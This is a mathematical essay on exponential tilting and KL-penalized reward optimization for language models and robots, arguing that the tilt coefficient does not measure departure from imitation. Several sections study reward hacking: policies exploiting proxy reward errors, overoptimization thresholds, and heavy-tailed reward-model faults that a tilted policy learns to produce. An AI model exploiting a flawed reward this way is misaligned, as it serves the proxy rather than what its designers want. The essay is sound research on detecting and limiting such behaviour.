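# Why a tilt coefficient does not tell how far a policy departs from imitation

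## Tilting a base policy towards reward

Exponential tilting changes a probability distribution so that it favours outputs with a high score. In machine learning the distribution is usually a policy, a rule that gives each possible output a probability: the replies a language model might write, or the movements a robot might make. The starting point is the base policy, π0, which imitates something, such as the text in a pretraining corpus or the recorded actions of human drivers. A reward function r attaches a number to every output y, and a tilt coefficient β sets how much that number counts. The tilted policy multiplies each base probability by an exponential of the reward and rescales:

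π_β(y) = π0(y) · exp(β r(y)) / Z(β), where Z(β) = Σ π0(y) · exp(β r(y)).

Z(β) is the normalizing constant, which makes the new probabilities sum to one. A base policy with only four outputs shows the effect.

| Output | Reward | β = 0 | β = 1 | β = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 60% | 26.3% | 0.002% |
| B | 1 | 30% | 35.7% | 0.1% |
| C | 2 | 9% | 29.2% | 5.7% |
| D | 3 | 1% | 8.8% | 94.2% |
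| Mean reward | | 0.51 | 1.20 | 2.94 |
| KL divergence from base (nats) | | 0 | 0.38 | 4.25 |

At β = 0, every multiplier is 1 and the policy is pure imitation. At β = 1, each extra point of reward multiplies an output's odds by about 2.7. At β = 5, it multiplies them by about 148, and D, which the base policy produces one time in a hundred, gets almost all the probability. An output with base probability zero stays at zero under any β, so as β grows without limit, all the probability goes to the highest-reward output that the base policy can produce.

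The last row of the table uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(π‖π0) = Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π0(y)).

The likelihood ratio π(y)/π0(y) is how many times likelier an output y is under the new policy than under the base policy. KL divergence is the average natural log of this ratio over the new policy's outputs, measured in nats. It is zero only when the two policies are identical, and infinite when the new policy can produce something the base policy cannot. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, interpret it as the amount of evidence that an observer, unsure which policy is acting, should expect to collect for the new policy when it is in fact the one acting.

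The exponential form looks arbitrary, but it solves a natural problem. Suppose a designer wants a high mean reward and charges a price λ, the penalty coefficient, for every nat of divergence from the base. The quantity to maximize is E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π0), where E_π[r] is the mean reward under π. Take any candidate policy π and average log(π/π_β) over its outputs. The definition of the tilted policy gives

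KL(π‖π_β) = KL(π‖π0) − β E_π[r] + log Z(β).

Setting λ = 1/β and rearranging,

E_π[r] − λ KL(π‖π0) = λ log Z(β) − λ KL(π‖π_β).

Only the final term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative, so the best π makes it zero, and that π is the tilted policy. This requires only that Z(β) be finite. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (Dymetman, 2026) derives this and several related results from the same few lines of algebra. In the table's example, with λ = 1, the tilted policy at β = 1 scores 0.82 on the penalized objective and the base policy scores 0.51. A policy that always outputs D scores −1.61, because the base policy gives D a probability of only 0.01, which makes the KL divergence 4.61 nats.

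Dymetman traces the result through control theory and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning in the 2000s and remarks that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it. The result is specific to KL divergence. In *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi (2026) compare it with a penalty based on Wasserstein distance, which penalizes moving an output. Under that penalty, the best policy shifts each base output towards higher reward nearby instead of reweighting the base.

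### Three practices with one form

The commonest use is KL-regularized training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which of two texts a person would prefer, then adjust a language model to score well on it while paying a KL penalty for leaving the pretrained model. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, ask what the penalty is for. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the single best-scoring text, or on the few that tie. That would happen even with a perfect reward and perfect exploration, and researchers have seen milder versions of the collapse, as repetitive and less fluent text, in translation, summarization and dialogue. (Korbak and colleagues concede that for some tasks, translation among them, one may care only about the single best output,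 though they still see value in a full distribution, for instance as a measure of the model's uncertainty.)

With the penalty, the target becomes a Bayesian posterior. The base policy is the prior, exp(r/λ) acts as the evidence, and the tilted policy is the result of updating the prior on that evidence. Training then amounts to variational inference, which searches a restricted family of distributions for the one closest to the posterior. On this view, the reward may describe the wrong target and, independently, training may fail to reach the target it describes. According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 10*, developers of reasoning models often dropped the penalty to speed up learning, and the regularization now returning with large-scale tool use limits drift from the policy that generated the training samples rather than from a fixed reference model.

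Developers can also leave the model unchanged and reweight its outputs during sampling. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, explain that sampling exactly from the tilted policy is infeasible for a language model because choosing even one token would require a sum over every possible continuation. Soft best-of-n approximates the tilted policy by drawing n outputs from the base policy, giving each a weight exp(β r), and picking one at random in proportion to the weights. *Multiple Importance Sampling for Guided Speculative Inference* (2026) treats this as importance resampling, a standard statistical method for turning samples from one distribution into approximate samples from another. Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, cite a proof that the KL divergence between the tilted policy and the sampled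 one shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

The remaining practice starts from prediction. Given a model of what people do, one can ask what they do in the cases that turn out well. Bayes' rule answers with π0(y) · p(success | y), suitably rescaled, which is a tilted policy with β = 1 and the log-likelihood of success as its reward. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs the same step backwards and defines an "optimality variable" whose likelihood is the exponential of the scaled reward, so that sampling good outputs becomes conditioning on optimality. Raising the likelihood to a power w, the guidance weight, gives

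π_w(y) ∝ π0(y) · p(success | y)^w,

and w is then exactly the tilt coefficient. At w = 2 the policy is what one would predict after hearing that the output had succeeded in two independent trials. *Stay on topic with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2023) applies the formula to text, with "begins with this prompt" in the place of success, and Frans, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator*, apply it to robot control and other decision problems.

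Notation in this literature is inconsistent and easy to misread. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) uses β for the tilt coefficient, while many others use β for its reciprocal. Dymetman's β and λ are the reverse of the ones used here.

| Source | Symbol there | Meaning here |
|---|---|---|
| Dandapanthula and colleagues | β | tilt coefficient β |
| Wang and colleagues | β | tilt coefficient β |
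| Khalaf and colleagues | λ | tilt coefficient β |
| Korbak and colleagues | β | penalty coefficient λ |
| Frans and colleagues | β | penalty coefficient λ |
| Moitra and colleagues | λ | penalty coefficient λ |
| Dymetman | β and λ | λ and β |

Confusing a tilt coefficient with a penalty can greatly change the resulting policy. In the four-output example, D has a probability of 1.3% if β = 0.1 is a tilt coefficient, but 99.96% if it is a penalty, which corresponds to a tilt coefficient of 10.

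### The coefficient as a dial

The coefficient β or w does not tell how far a policy departs from imitation, though it is easy to read it as a dial between imitation and maximization. Frans and colleagues call the guidance weight a "convenient, controllable knob", and Khalaf and colleagues describe the coefficient in soft best-of-n as a smooth interpolation between exploiting a reward and keeping to the reference policy. An early forum post, *renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, suggests going between imitation and maximization because both have flaws. Another, *soft optimization makes the value target bigger*, quotes the researcher Abram Demski's wish for a theory that would give the best setting of a "slider" between alignment and capabilities.

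A cloned policy is at best as good as its data, and it can be worse. The post on Rényi divergence illustrates this with a Sudoku that a human and a machine can both solve. The machine cannot solve it in the human's way, so its imitation of the human mostly produces failed grids, and a policy that stays close to that imitation fails too.

Maximizing reward has a different problem because the reward is nearly always a stand-in for what the designer wants. Dandapanthula and colleagues give a simple example. The base policy produces a bad output with a small probability ε, and a good one otherwise. The true reward is 0 for a good output and −1 for a bad one, but the stand-in reward gives 0 to a good output and a positive score γ to a bad one. Let ε be 1% and γ be 1. On outputs from the base policy, the stand-in looks accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.04, because the outputs it scores wrongly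 are rare. Tilting towards the stand-in raises the share of bad outputs to 2.7% at β = 1, 60% at β = 5 and 99.6% at β = 10.

A moderate tilt may improve on the data without exploiting the reward's mistakes. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller proxy models on its labels, and optimized language models against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Khalaf and colleagues call the turning point the hacking threshold, and prove that for a broad class of sampling methods the true reward has at most one turning point as the setting increases. The theorem also allows the true reward to rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall before it rises, in which case the middle is the worst place to stop. Where a peak does exist,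 the theorem does not tie it to a particular value of β that would carry over to another reward or base policy.

### Departure and optimization strength

The tilt coefficient β is hard to interpret partly because it merges how far the policy has moved from the base (its departure) with how strongly the policy selects for reward (its optimization strength). Writers use the same vocabulary for both. Dandapanthula and colleagues call β "optimization pressure", whereas Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, measure "optimization effort" by a budget of KL divergence.

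For a fixed base policy and reward, departure and mean reward rise together along the tilted family, as in the table above. They need not rise together for policies outside that family. With the same four outputs, a policy that produces A 83% of the time and D 17% of the time has a mean reward of 0.51, the same as the base policy's, yet it lies 0.75 nats from the base, about twice as far as the tilted policy at β = 1. If a different base policy already gives its best output 95% of the time, a policy that always chooses that output maximizes mean reward but lies only 0.05 nats from that base.

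Experiments also show that different training or sampling methods can reach similar performance at quite different KL divergences. Gao and colleagues compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n, which draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the highest-scoring one. Reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence to raise the gold score, and far more to spoil it. The two methods looked much more alike when the gold score was plotted against the proxy score instead. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence should not be used to compare the amount of optimization between methods, since a policy can change in ways unrelated to reward, and a small, well-aimed change can alter its behaviour greatly. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning could perform similarly on a new task at quite different KL divergences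 from the original model, and that the divergence predicted how much of its earlier abilities the model forgot.

The value of β alone does not determine how far a policy departs from imitation or how strongly it selects for reward. The first matters to a designer worried about lost abilities or strange outputs, and both matter to one worried about an exploitable reward.

### Departure from which base?

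Any statement of how far a policy departs from imitation also has to name the base policy. Suppose that 80% of people choose X, which works a quarter of the time, and 20% choose Y, which works three quarters of the time. A policy that imitates everyone picks Y 20% of the time, while one that imitates only the people who succeeded picks it 43% of the time. Both are imitation, but the second is also what we get by tilting the first towards success with w = 1. With w = 2, the policy picks Y 69% of the time, and its KL divergence is 0.57 nats from the policy that imitates everyone and 0.14 nats from the one that imitates only the people who succeeded.

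Papers on guidance differ over whether a coefficient of 0 means the unconditional or the conditional model. In *Simplex Diffusion Models* (2026), a weight of 0 means the unconditional model and 1 means the conditional one. In *GATS* (2024), which applies guidance to agents that follow written instructions, a weight of 0 means the conditional policy, so the 0.5 used in its experiments corresponds to w = 1.5 on the first scale. *Probability-Flow Distillation* (2026) describes guidance as a tilt of the conditional model with exponent γ − 1, where γ is what others call w. The same outputs therefore appear to be at different distances from "no tilt" depending on which description is used.

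A base policy can also differ from whatever it imitates. Cohen and colleagues point out that KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, so two policies can each be close to a third and infinitely far from each other. Suppose a trusted person never takes a certain action, and a model trained on that person's behaviour gives the action a tiny probability because it cannot rule it out. The model is a good imitation by the usual measure. A new policy identical to the model has zero divergence from its base but infinite divergence from the person.

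## From coefficient to divergence, and the effect of reward scale

Once the base policy and the reward are both fixed, the tilt coefficient does determine how far the tilted policy lies from the base. The link runs through one function,

K(β) = log E₀[exp(β r)],

where E₀ is the mean over the base policy's outputs. K(β) is the logarithm of the normalizing constant Z(β), and statisticians call it the cumulant function.

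Dividing the tilted policy by the base policy and taking logs gives

log(π_β(y)/π0(y)) = β r(y) − K(β).

Averaging this over the tilted policy's outputs gives the KL divergence:

KL(π_β‖π0) = β E_β[r] − K(β),

where E_β is the mean under the tilted policy. Differentiating K gives the mean reward:

K′(β) = E₀[r exp(β r)] / E₀[exp(β r)] = E_β[r].

The middle expression weights each base output by exp(β r) and divides by the average weight, which is exactly what tilting does. Substituting,

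KL(π_β‖π0) = β K′(β) − K(β).

Differentiating once more, the two K′ terms cancel:

dKL/dβ = K′(β) + β K″(β) − K′(β) = β K″(β).

The second derivative K″(β) works out as E_β[r²] − (E_β[r])², the variance of the reward under the tilted policy. So

dKL/dβ = β Var_β(r).

In *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove both identities for robot-control policies. They conclude that KL divergence never falls as β rises, because a variance cannot be negative. Statisticians use the same calculus in forecasting when they tilt a predictive distribution until its mean matches a target. Tallman and West (2022) work through it in *On Entropic Tilting and Predictive Conditioning*.

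When β is small, the tilted policy barely differs from the base, and its reward variance is close to the base policy's own variance, Var(r). Treating that variance as constant and integrating gives

KL(π_β‖π0) ≈ β² Var(r)/2.

*Steered Not Stirred* (2026), which studies tilting towards a mixture of stand-in rewards, uses an expansion of this kind with an error of order β³. In the four-output example from the previous section, the base variance is 0.49. At β = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.0024 nats and the exact value is 0.0026. At β = 1 it gives 0.24 against an exact 0.38, and at β = 5 it gives 6.1 against 4.25. The approximation is too low at the two smaller values of β and too high at β = 5 because the variance changes with β. Tilting first spreads probability onto the rarer, better outputs, which raises the variance to 0.87 at β = 1. By β = 5 nearly all the probability is on D, the variance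 has fallen to 0.06, and further increases in β hardly change the policy.

### The units of β

Multiplying every reward by a constant c has the same effect on the tilted policy as multiplying β by c, because the exponent β · (c r) equals (cβ) · r. For example, recording rewards in cents instead of dollars without changing β is equivalent to raising β a hundredfold. The coefficient β therefore has units of one over reward (and the penalty coefficient λ has units of reward per nat), so a setting such as β = 1 can't be interpreted without knowing the units of the reward.

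Adding a constant a to every reward, by contrast, does not change the policy, which depends only on differences between rewards. The shift multiplies every weight and the normalizing constant by exp(βa), so the factor cancels.

An example in *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026) shows how the effect of a coefficient depends on the scale of the reward. The method subtracts from the reward a coefficient times the KL divergence between the outcomes an action leads to and those the designer prefers. This divergence compares outcomes rather than policies, but the argument about units still applies. One action earns no reward and matches the preferred outcomes perfectly. The other earns a reward of 1 and has a divergence of log 4, about 1.39 nats. The better choice switches from the second action to the first when the coefficient passes 1/log 4, or about 0.72. If the designer had scaled the reward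 to 100, the switch would come at about 72. Wu and colleagues conclude that a coefficient of 1 has no universal meaning as a balance between the two terms.

Inspecting the policies does not reveal the coefficient either. Their log-likelihood ratio is β r(y) − K(β), which determines the reward only up to a positive multiple and an added constant. *DreOPD* (Lin, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training image generators, notes this and makes use of it. If a fine-tuned "teacher" model is a tilted version of some reference model, one can go beyond the teacher by raising the likelihood ratio between the two to a power greater than 1, without knowing the reward. A power of 1 gives the teacher, so the power measures tilt in units of the teacher's own tilt.

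But that unit depends on the reference. If the reference is the pretrained model, a power of 1.5 produces 1.5 times the teacher's tilt, measured from the pretrained model. If the reference is a degraded model, tilted away from the reward as strongly as the teacher is tilted towards it, the same power produces twice the teacher's tilt, again measured from the pretrained model.

### Gaussian rewards

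The effect of scale is easiest to see when the base policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Then

K(β) = βμ + β²σ²/2 and K′(β) = μ + βσ²,

so that

KL(π_β‖π0) = β(μ + βσ²) − βμ − β²σ²/2 = β²σ²/2.

The small-β approximation is exact when the reward is normally distributed, because tilting then moves the mean by βσ² and does not change the variance. Three rewards that differ only in spread give very different results at β = 1.

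| Standard deviation of reward | Rise in mean reward at β = 1 | KL divergence at β = 1 (nats) | β that gives 0.5 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.33 |

A sixfold difference in spread becomes a 36-fold difference in divergence. Tallman and West suggest making KL divergence easier to interpret by converting the evidence it measures into a probability. An observer who starts undecided between the base and the tilted policy, and then receives that average amount of evidence, ends up 53% sure of the tilted policy in the first row, 62% in the second and 99% in the third. So at the same coefficient, a single output may be almost useless for telling the two policies apart, or nearly enough to do so conclusively.

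### The coefficient as a price

If β does not measure distance, it does measure something else. As β rises, the mean reward grows at the rate K″(β) and the KL divergence at the rate β K″(β). Dividing one by the other,

dKL/dE_β[r] = β.

The coefficient β is the rate, in nats per unit of reward, at which the policy's divergence from imitation grows with its mean reward. Tallman and West derive this as a gradient and remark that it is apparently not well known.

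The tilt coefficient gives the rate at which divergence from the imitation policy grows with mean reward, which does not determine the total divergence. In all three rows of the Gaussian table, the next small gain in reward adds divergence at a rate of 1 nat per unit, but the policies have already diverged by 0.125, 0.5 and 4.5 nats. In the four-output example at β = 5, the rate is 5 nats per unit, and there is almost no reward left to gain. Always choosing D would add 0.06 to the mean reward and another 0.36 nats of divergence.

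Even with a pass-or-fail reward, whose unit is unambiguous, the tilt coefficient β does not determine how far a policy moves from its base. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses KL divergence from the base policy to measure the total change needed to reach a given pass rate. At β = 3, divergence grows at the margin by 0.03 nats per percentage point of pass rate. A base policy that passes 20% of the time moves to 83%, with a total divergence of 0.93 nats, while one that passes 95% of the time moves to 99.7%, with a divergence of only 0.04. However large β becomes, the divergence cannot exceed −log of the base pass rate, which is 1.61 nats for the first policy and 0.05 for the second.

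*Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026) works in the opposite direction, starting from a target mean reward and finding the policy nearest to the base that reaches it. That policy is a tilted version of the base, with β determined by the target. If the base policy already meets the target, β is zero. Tallman and West show that, for small changes, the required β is roughly the desired rise in mean reward divided by the reward variance. A rise of 0.1 needs a β of about 0.4 when the reward's standard deviation is 0.5, and about 0.01 when it is 3.

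There is still a good case for fixing λ. If the reward is in dollars and a designer can say how much it is worth to avoid a nat of departure from imitation, then λ is in dollars per nat. The tilted policy is then the best available, and the shortfall of any other policy, which Dandapanthula and colleagues call its regret, is also in dollars.

A fixed coefficient also puts departure where it raises reward most. Suppose two equally common tasks have Gaussian rewards, one with a standard deviation of $0.50 and the other of $3. At β = 1 per dollar, the policies depart from imitation by 0.125 and 4.5 nats and gain $0.25 and $9, for a total of $9.25. Splitting the same 4.625 nats equally between the tasks would gain only about $7.53. A defender of a fixed coefficient can fairly say that the policies *ought* to depart by different amounts, and that a coefficient that produced equal departures would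 be worse.

The argument holds only if the reward keeps the same real unit from one use to the next and a nat of departure is equally bad wherever it occurs. Money, time saved and tests passed may satisfy the first requirement. Learned reward models are a harder case. The spread of their scores depends on how noisy the labels were and how long training went on, even though developers usually train them to a seemingly natural unit, in which the difference between two scores is the log-odds that a person prefers one text to the other. A model that can rank every training pair correctly can always reduce its loss further by scaling up its scores, without learning anything new about preferences. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that reward models trained under different settings can have very different output ranges.

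### Does the best coefficient change with the reward?

In the same study, Ivison and colleagues varied the KL penalty coefficient while training TÜLU 2, a 13-billion-parameter model, against reward models of 13 billion and 70 billion parameters. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard algorithm in 2024 for training language models against a reward model with a KL penalty. With the smaller reward model, overall performance fell sharply as the penalty shrank. With the larger one, the penalty could be reduced further, and doing so improved results. They settled on λ = 0.05 in general and λ = 0.0325 for the larger reward models, which correspond to tilt coefficients of 20 and about 31.

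The best setting also depended on the test. The lowest penalty gave the best score on AlpacaEval 2, where GPT-4 judges the answers, but accuracy on school mathematics problems dropped. Both reward models were trained on GPT-4's preferences, so optimizing harder against them also raised the scores GPT-4 gave.

The experiment does not show whether reward scale explains the change from 0.05 to 0.0325. Ivison and colleagues attribute the change to reward model quality, arguing that larger models are harder to exploit, so a policy can safely be optimized further against them. But they did not normalize the rewards, and if the larger model's scores were spread about 35% less widely, the two coefficients would describe equally strong tilts. Ivison and colleagues also report that their PPO runs were quite robust to differences in output range, which counts somewhat against a pure scale explanation.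 I would not give this much weight, since training can be robust even when policies end up at different distances from the base.

Scale and quality do come apart in the mathematics. Let t be the reward that the designer really cares about and r the learned stand-in. *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) gives the general rule that, as β rises, the mean of any quantity changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the reward in the exponent. For a small tilt, the true reward therefore rises by about β ρ σ_t σ_r, where σ_t and σ_r are the two standard deviations and ρ is the correlation between t and r under the base policy. The KL divergence is about β²σ_r²/2, so βσ_r is about √(2 KL), and

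rise in true reward ≈ ρ σ_t √(2 KL).

The spread of the learned reward no longer appears in the formula, but its quality does, as ρ. Two reward models that differ only in scale produce exactly the same policies at different values of β. Rescaling cannot remove a difference in quality. At a divergence of 0.5 nats, a model whose correlation with the true reward is 0.9 raises the true reward by 0.9 standard deviations, while one with a correlation of 0.6 raises it by 0.6.

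For larger tilts, Dong and colleagues bound the damage that errors in the reward can do. If a learned reward is never wrong by more than ε, the policy tilted towards the true reward has a KL divergence of at most 2βε from the policy tilted towards the learned one. Rescaling the reward multiplies ε and divides the equivalent β by the same number, so the bound does not change. They infer that no single β can both exploit a reliable reward estimate and protect against an unreliable one. The bound is a worst case, and large errors may do little harm if they fall evenly on good and bad outputs. Still, the point concerns only the quality of the reward estimate, and would hold even if everyone used the same reward units.

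Dufour, Degeorge and colleagues (2026) state in *MIRO*, a study of text-to-image models, that no penalty coefficient is universally best and that developers must tune it for each reward, dataset and model. Their reasons mix the two effects with a third: rewards differ in scale and distribution, and base policies differ in how much probability they already give to high-reward images. They base this argument on the formula for the tilted policy, not on a sweep over coefficients.

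### Normalizing the reward

The problem of scale, at least, has a simple remedy, which offline reinforcement learning has used for years. In offline reinforcement learning, an algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded actions and must balance an action's estimated value against staying close to the recordings. Scott Fujimoto and Shixiang Shane Gu's TD3+BC (2021) adds the two terms, using squared distance from the recorded action instead of KL divergence. Estimated values can differ greatly in size between tasks, so TD3+BC divides them by their mean absolute size in each batch and multiplies by a constant, 2.5 by default. Multiplying all the values by ten therefore does not change the balance.

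Adding the same number to every value leaves the exact tilted policy unchanged, but it changes the weighting when values are divided by their mean size. Normally distributed values with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 have a mean absolute size of about 0.8. Adding 100 to each raises the mean size to 100, so the same constant of 2.5 gives differences in value about 125 times less weight, even though those differences are unchanged. Dividing by the standard deviation avoids this. Setting β = b/σ makes the coefficient b unitless, and for Gaussian rewards the KL divergence is then b²/2 on any scale.

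Dufour and colleagues normalize more drastically, sorting each reward's scores into equally populated bins before training an image model on them. Models trained on different rewards, from aesthetic appeal to scientific accuracy, then all seemed to do best at guidance settings of about 5 to 7. One would hope for such agreement from a common scale, but without a matching sweep on raw scores, it is weak evidence that the binning was responsible. Guidance weights are also easier to compare across rewards to begin with, because they multiply a log-likelihood, which has its own unit.

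Dividing the reward by its standard deviation standardizes the units of β and the first term of the small-β approximation, but not the exact divergence, which depends on the variance under the *tilted* policy. Rewards with equal variance under the base policy can therefore give different divergences at the same β. By Tallman and West's formula for Poisson-distributed scores, a reward with variance 1 gives a divergence of 1 nat at β = 1, twice the Gaussian figure.

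## Reward tails under the base policy

The next term of the small-β approximation depends on the reward's skew. It comes from the series for the cumulant function,

K(β) = κ1β + κ2β²/2 + κ3β³/6 + …,

where κ1 is the mean reward under the base policy, κ2 is the variance, and κ3 is the third cumulant, the average cubed distance from the mean. κ3 measures skew: it is positive when the long tail is on the high-reward side and negative when it is on the low side. Substituting the series into βK′(β) − K(β) cancels the mean and leaves

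KL(π_β‖π0) ≈ β²κ2/2 + β³κ3/3.

For the Poisson reward with variance 1, κ3 is also 1, so at β = 1 the second term raises the estimate from 0.5 to 0.83 nats. The exact value is 1 nat.

Some simple rewards, all with variance 1, show how much shape matters. A fair coin that pays +1 or −1 has the normalizing constant (e^β + e^−β)/2 = cosh β. So K(β) = log cosh β, K′(β) = tanh β, and the KL divergence is β tanh β − log cosh β. A Gaussian reward gives β²/2, as before. An exponential reward has density e^−r for r ≥ 0, and

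Z(β) = ∫ e^(βr) e^−r dr = 1/(1 − β) for β < 1.

Then K(β) = −log(1 − β) and K′(β) = 1/(1 − β), so

KL(π_β‖π0) = β/(1 − β) + log(1 − β).

Flipping the exponential reward, so that its long tail is on the low side, gives log(1 + β) − β/(1 + β).

| Reward with variance 1 | κ3 | KL at β = 0.5 (nats) | KL at β = 0.9 (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, flipped | −2 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Fair ±1 coin | 0 | 0.11 | 0.28 |
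| Gaussian | 0 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| Exponential | 2 | 0.31 | 6.70 |

At β = 0.9, an exponential reward distribution gives a divergence of 6.70 nats if its long tail extends toward high rewards, but 0.17 nats if the tail extends toward low rewards. For the high-reward tail, the approximation gives only 0.89 nats even with the skew term included.

Tilting the exponential reward distribution gives another exponential, with mean 1/(1 − β). The mean reward is 2 at β = 0.5, 10 at β = 0.9 and 100 at β = 0.99, where the KL divergence is 94 nats. At β = 1 the growth of e^r exactly cancels the decay of e^−r, so every reward from zero to infinity has equal weight. No probability distribution can weight rewards this way, so there is no tilted policy at β = 1, and there is none at higher β either.

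Reward distributions for language models also differ in shape. Aouad and colleagues scored 8,192 responses to each of four prompts and found that the distributions still differed after they matched the means and variances. *AdaBoN* (2025) reports strong left skew on most prompts for one pairing of language model and reward model, and much less for the same language model with two other reward models. For single-token outputs, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) reports the opposite skew, with most tokens scoring low and a few scoring far above the average.

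### Bounded, light and heavy tails

If the reward has a maximum r\*, and the base policy reaches it with probability m, the divergence has a ceiling. Since adding a constant to every reward changes nothing, the reward can be measured as a distance below r\*:

KL(π_β‖π0) = −β E_β[r\* − r] − log E₀[exp(−β(r\* − r))].

The first term is never positive, and the mean inside the logarithm is at least m because the best outputs contribute exp(0) = 1 with probability m. The divergence therefore cannot exceed log(1/m). It approaches that value as β grows and the policy concentrates on the best outputs. This extends the ceiling for pass-or-fail rewards to any bounded reward. For the coin, the ceiling is log 2, or 0.69 nats, and β = 10 and β = 1,000 give practically the same policy.

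In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also derive this number, as the divergence budget beyond which the best policy samples only from the top-scoring outputs. They add that m is usually zero when rewards vary continuously. The ceiling then disappears and the divergence keeps growing, but slowly. For a uniform reward, it grows like log β.

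A bounded reward can still move a policy far from the base policy at a small β. If the base policy passes a test 1% of the time, scaling the score to unit variance puts a pass about 10 points above a fail. The divergence is then 2.1 nats at β = 0.5 and 4.5 nats at β = 0.9, close to the maximum of 4.6. Both values are far above those for the fair coin.

An unbounded reward is light-tailed if its normalizing constant is finite for at least some positive β. With Gaussian tails, the constant is finite for every β. With exponential tails, it is finite only up to a limiting β, near which the KL divergence can grow without bound. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) covers both cases. If a reward's tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, no policy can raise the mean reward by more than σ√(2 KL). Only heavier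 tails allow a larger gain. For example, tilting a unit exponential reward at β = 0.9 raises its mean by 9 with a KL divergence of 6.70 nats, while a Gaussian reward with the same variance would allow at most 3.7. For these heavier tails, Mroueh's bound on the cumulant function holds only for β below 1/c, where c is a scale parameter for the tail, equal to 1 for the unit exponential.

With a heavy-tailed reward, the normalizing constant is infinite for every positive β. Pareto, lognormal and Student's t distributions all have tails that fall more slowly than any exponential, so exp(βr) eventually grows faster than the tail shrinks, however small β is. Tallman and West give a forecasting example with the Cauchy distribution, where no tilted distribution exists, and note that bounded scores avoid the problem. Raising the KL penalty does not help, because the highest attainable value of the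 penalized objective, λ log Z(1/λ), is infinite for every λ. Many heavy-tailed rewards nevertheless have a finite variance, so a designer can standardize them without noticing the problem.

### Extreme scores in a finite model

A language model with a length limit has finitely many outputs, each with a finite score, so its reward is bounded and its normalizing constant is always finite. But the bound may be irrelevant at the values of β that people use, or a few extreme scores may set it.

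Suppose the rewards are Gaussian with unit variance, except that one output in a billion triggers a fault in the reward model and scores 50. This changes the variance by 0.0000025, and a sample of a million outputs would miss the fault 99.9% of the time.

| β | Probability of the faulty output | KL (nats) | KL without the fault (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3% | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 31% | 5.8 | 0.08 |
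| 0.5 | 98% | 20.3 | 0.13 |

As β rises from 0.3 to 0.5, the policy goes from slightly better than the base to producing the fault almost every time. As a rough rule, outputs with total base probability p that score s points above the rest become most of what the policy produces once β exceeds log(1/p)/s, which here is 20.7/50, or 0.41. This change could not be predicted from the variance or skew of an ordinary sample.

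### Catastrophic Goodhart

Developers use a KL penalty partly to keep a policy where its reward model is accurate. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the measured reward as U = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the reward model's error. They prove that a small KL divergence does not guarantee this accuracy when X is heavy-tailed.

Their first theorem says that for any heavy-tailed reward distribution with a finite mean, there is another distribution with as high a mean as one likes and a KL divergence from the first as small as one likes. The proof constructs it. Choose a high threshold t and a constant c. Multiply the probability of every reward above t by the same factor, so that together they have probability c/t, and shrink the rest to make room. Since a probability of about c/t has moved to rewards of at least t, the mean rises by about c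 or more. If F(t) is the base probability of exceeding t, the cost is roughly

KL ≈ (c/t) · log(c / (t F(t))).

For a heavy tail, log(1/F(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the construction gains its reward with a KL divergence from the base policy that shrinks to zero as the threshold rises. For a unit exponential tail, log(1/F(t)) equals t, and the divergence tends to c nats instead.

A Pareto reward with F(t) = 1/t³ for t above 1 has a mean of 1.5. With c = 10 and t = 10,000, the chance of exceeding the threshold rises from one in a trillion to one in a thousand. This raises the mean reward to about 16.5, with a KL divergence from the base policy of 0.02 nats. With t = 1,000,000, the same increase in mean reward requires a divergence of 0.0003 nats.

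None of this has to improve the true value. Kwa and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the mean of a light-tailed quantity can barely change when the KL divergence is tiny. So if V is light-tailed and X makes U heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous measured reward but almost exactly the base policy's true value. A third theorem extends the result to policies that write text one token at a time, if the reward depends only on the finished text. These results do not require the error to be independent of the true value.

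Kwa and colleagues do not show that training would find such policies. They say these are only one family among many high-scoring ones, and think it more likely that the reward and the KL divergence would both grow without limit, which might let the true value grow too. They are more pessimistic about training that caps the divergence or adjusts the penalty to hit a KL target, where they expect the true value to end up near the base policy's. They support this expectation with a toy model of the trade-off but do not prove it.

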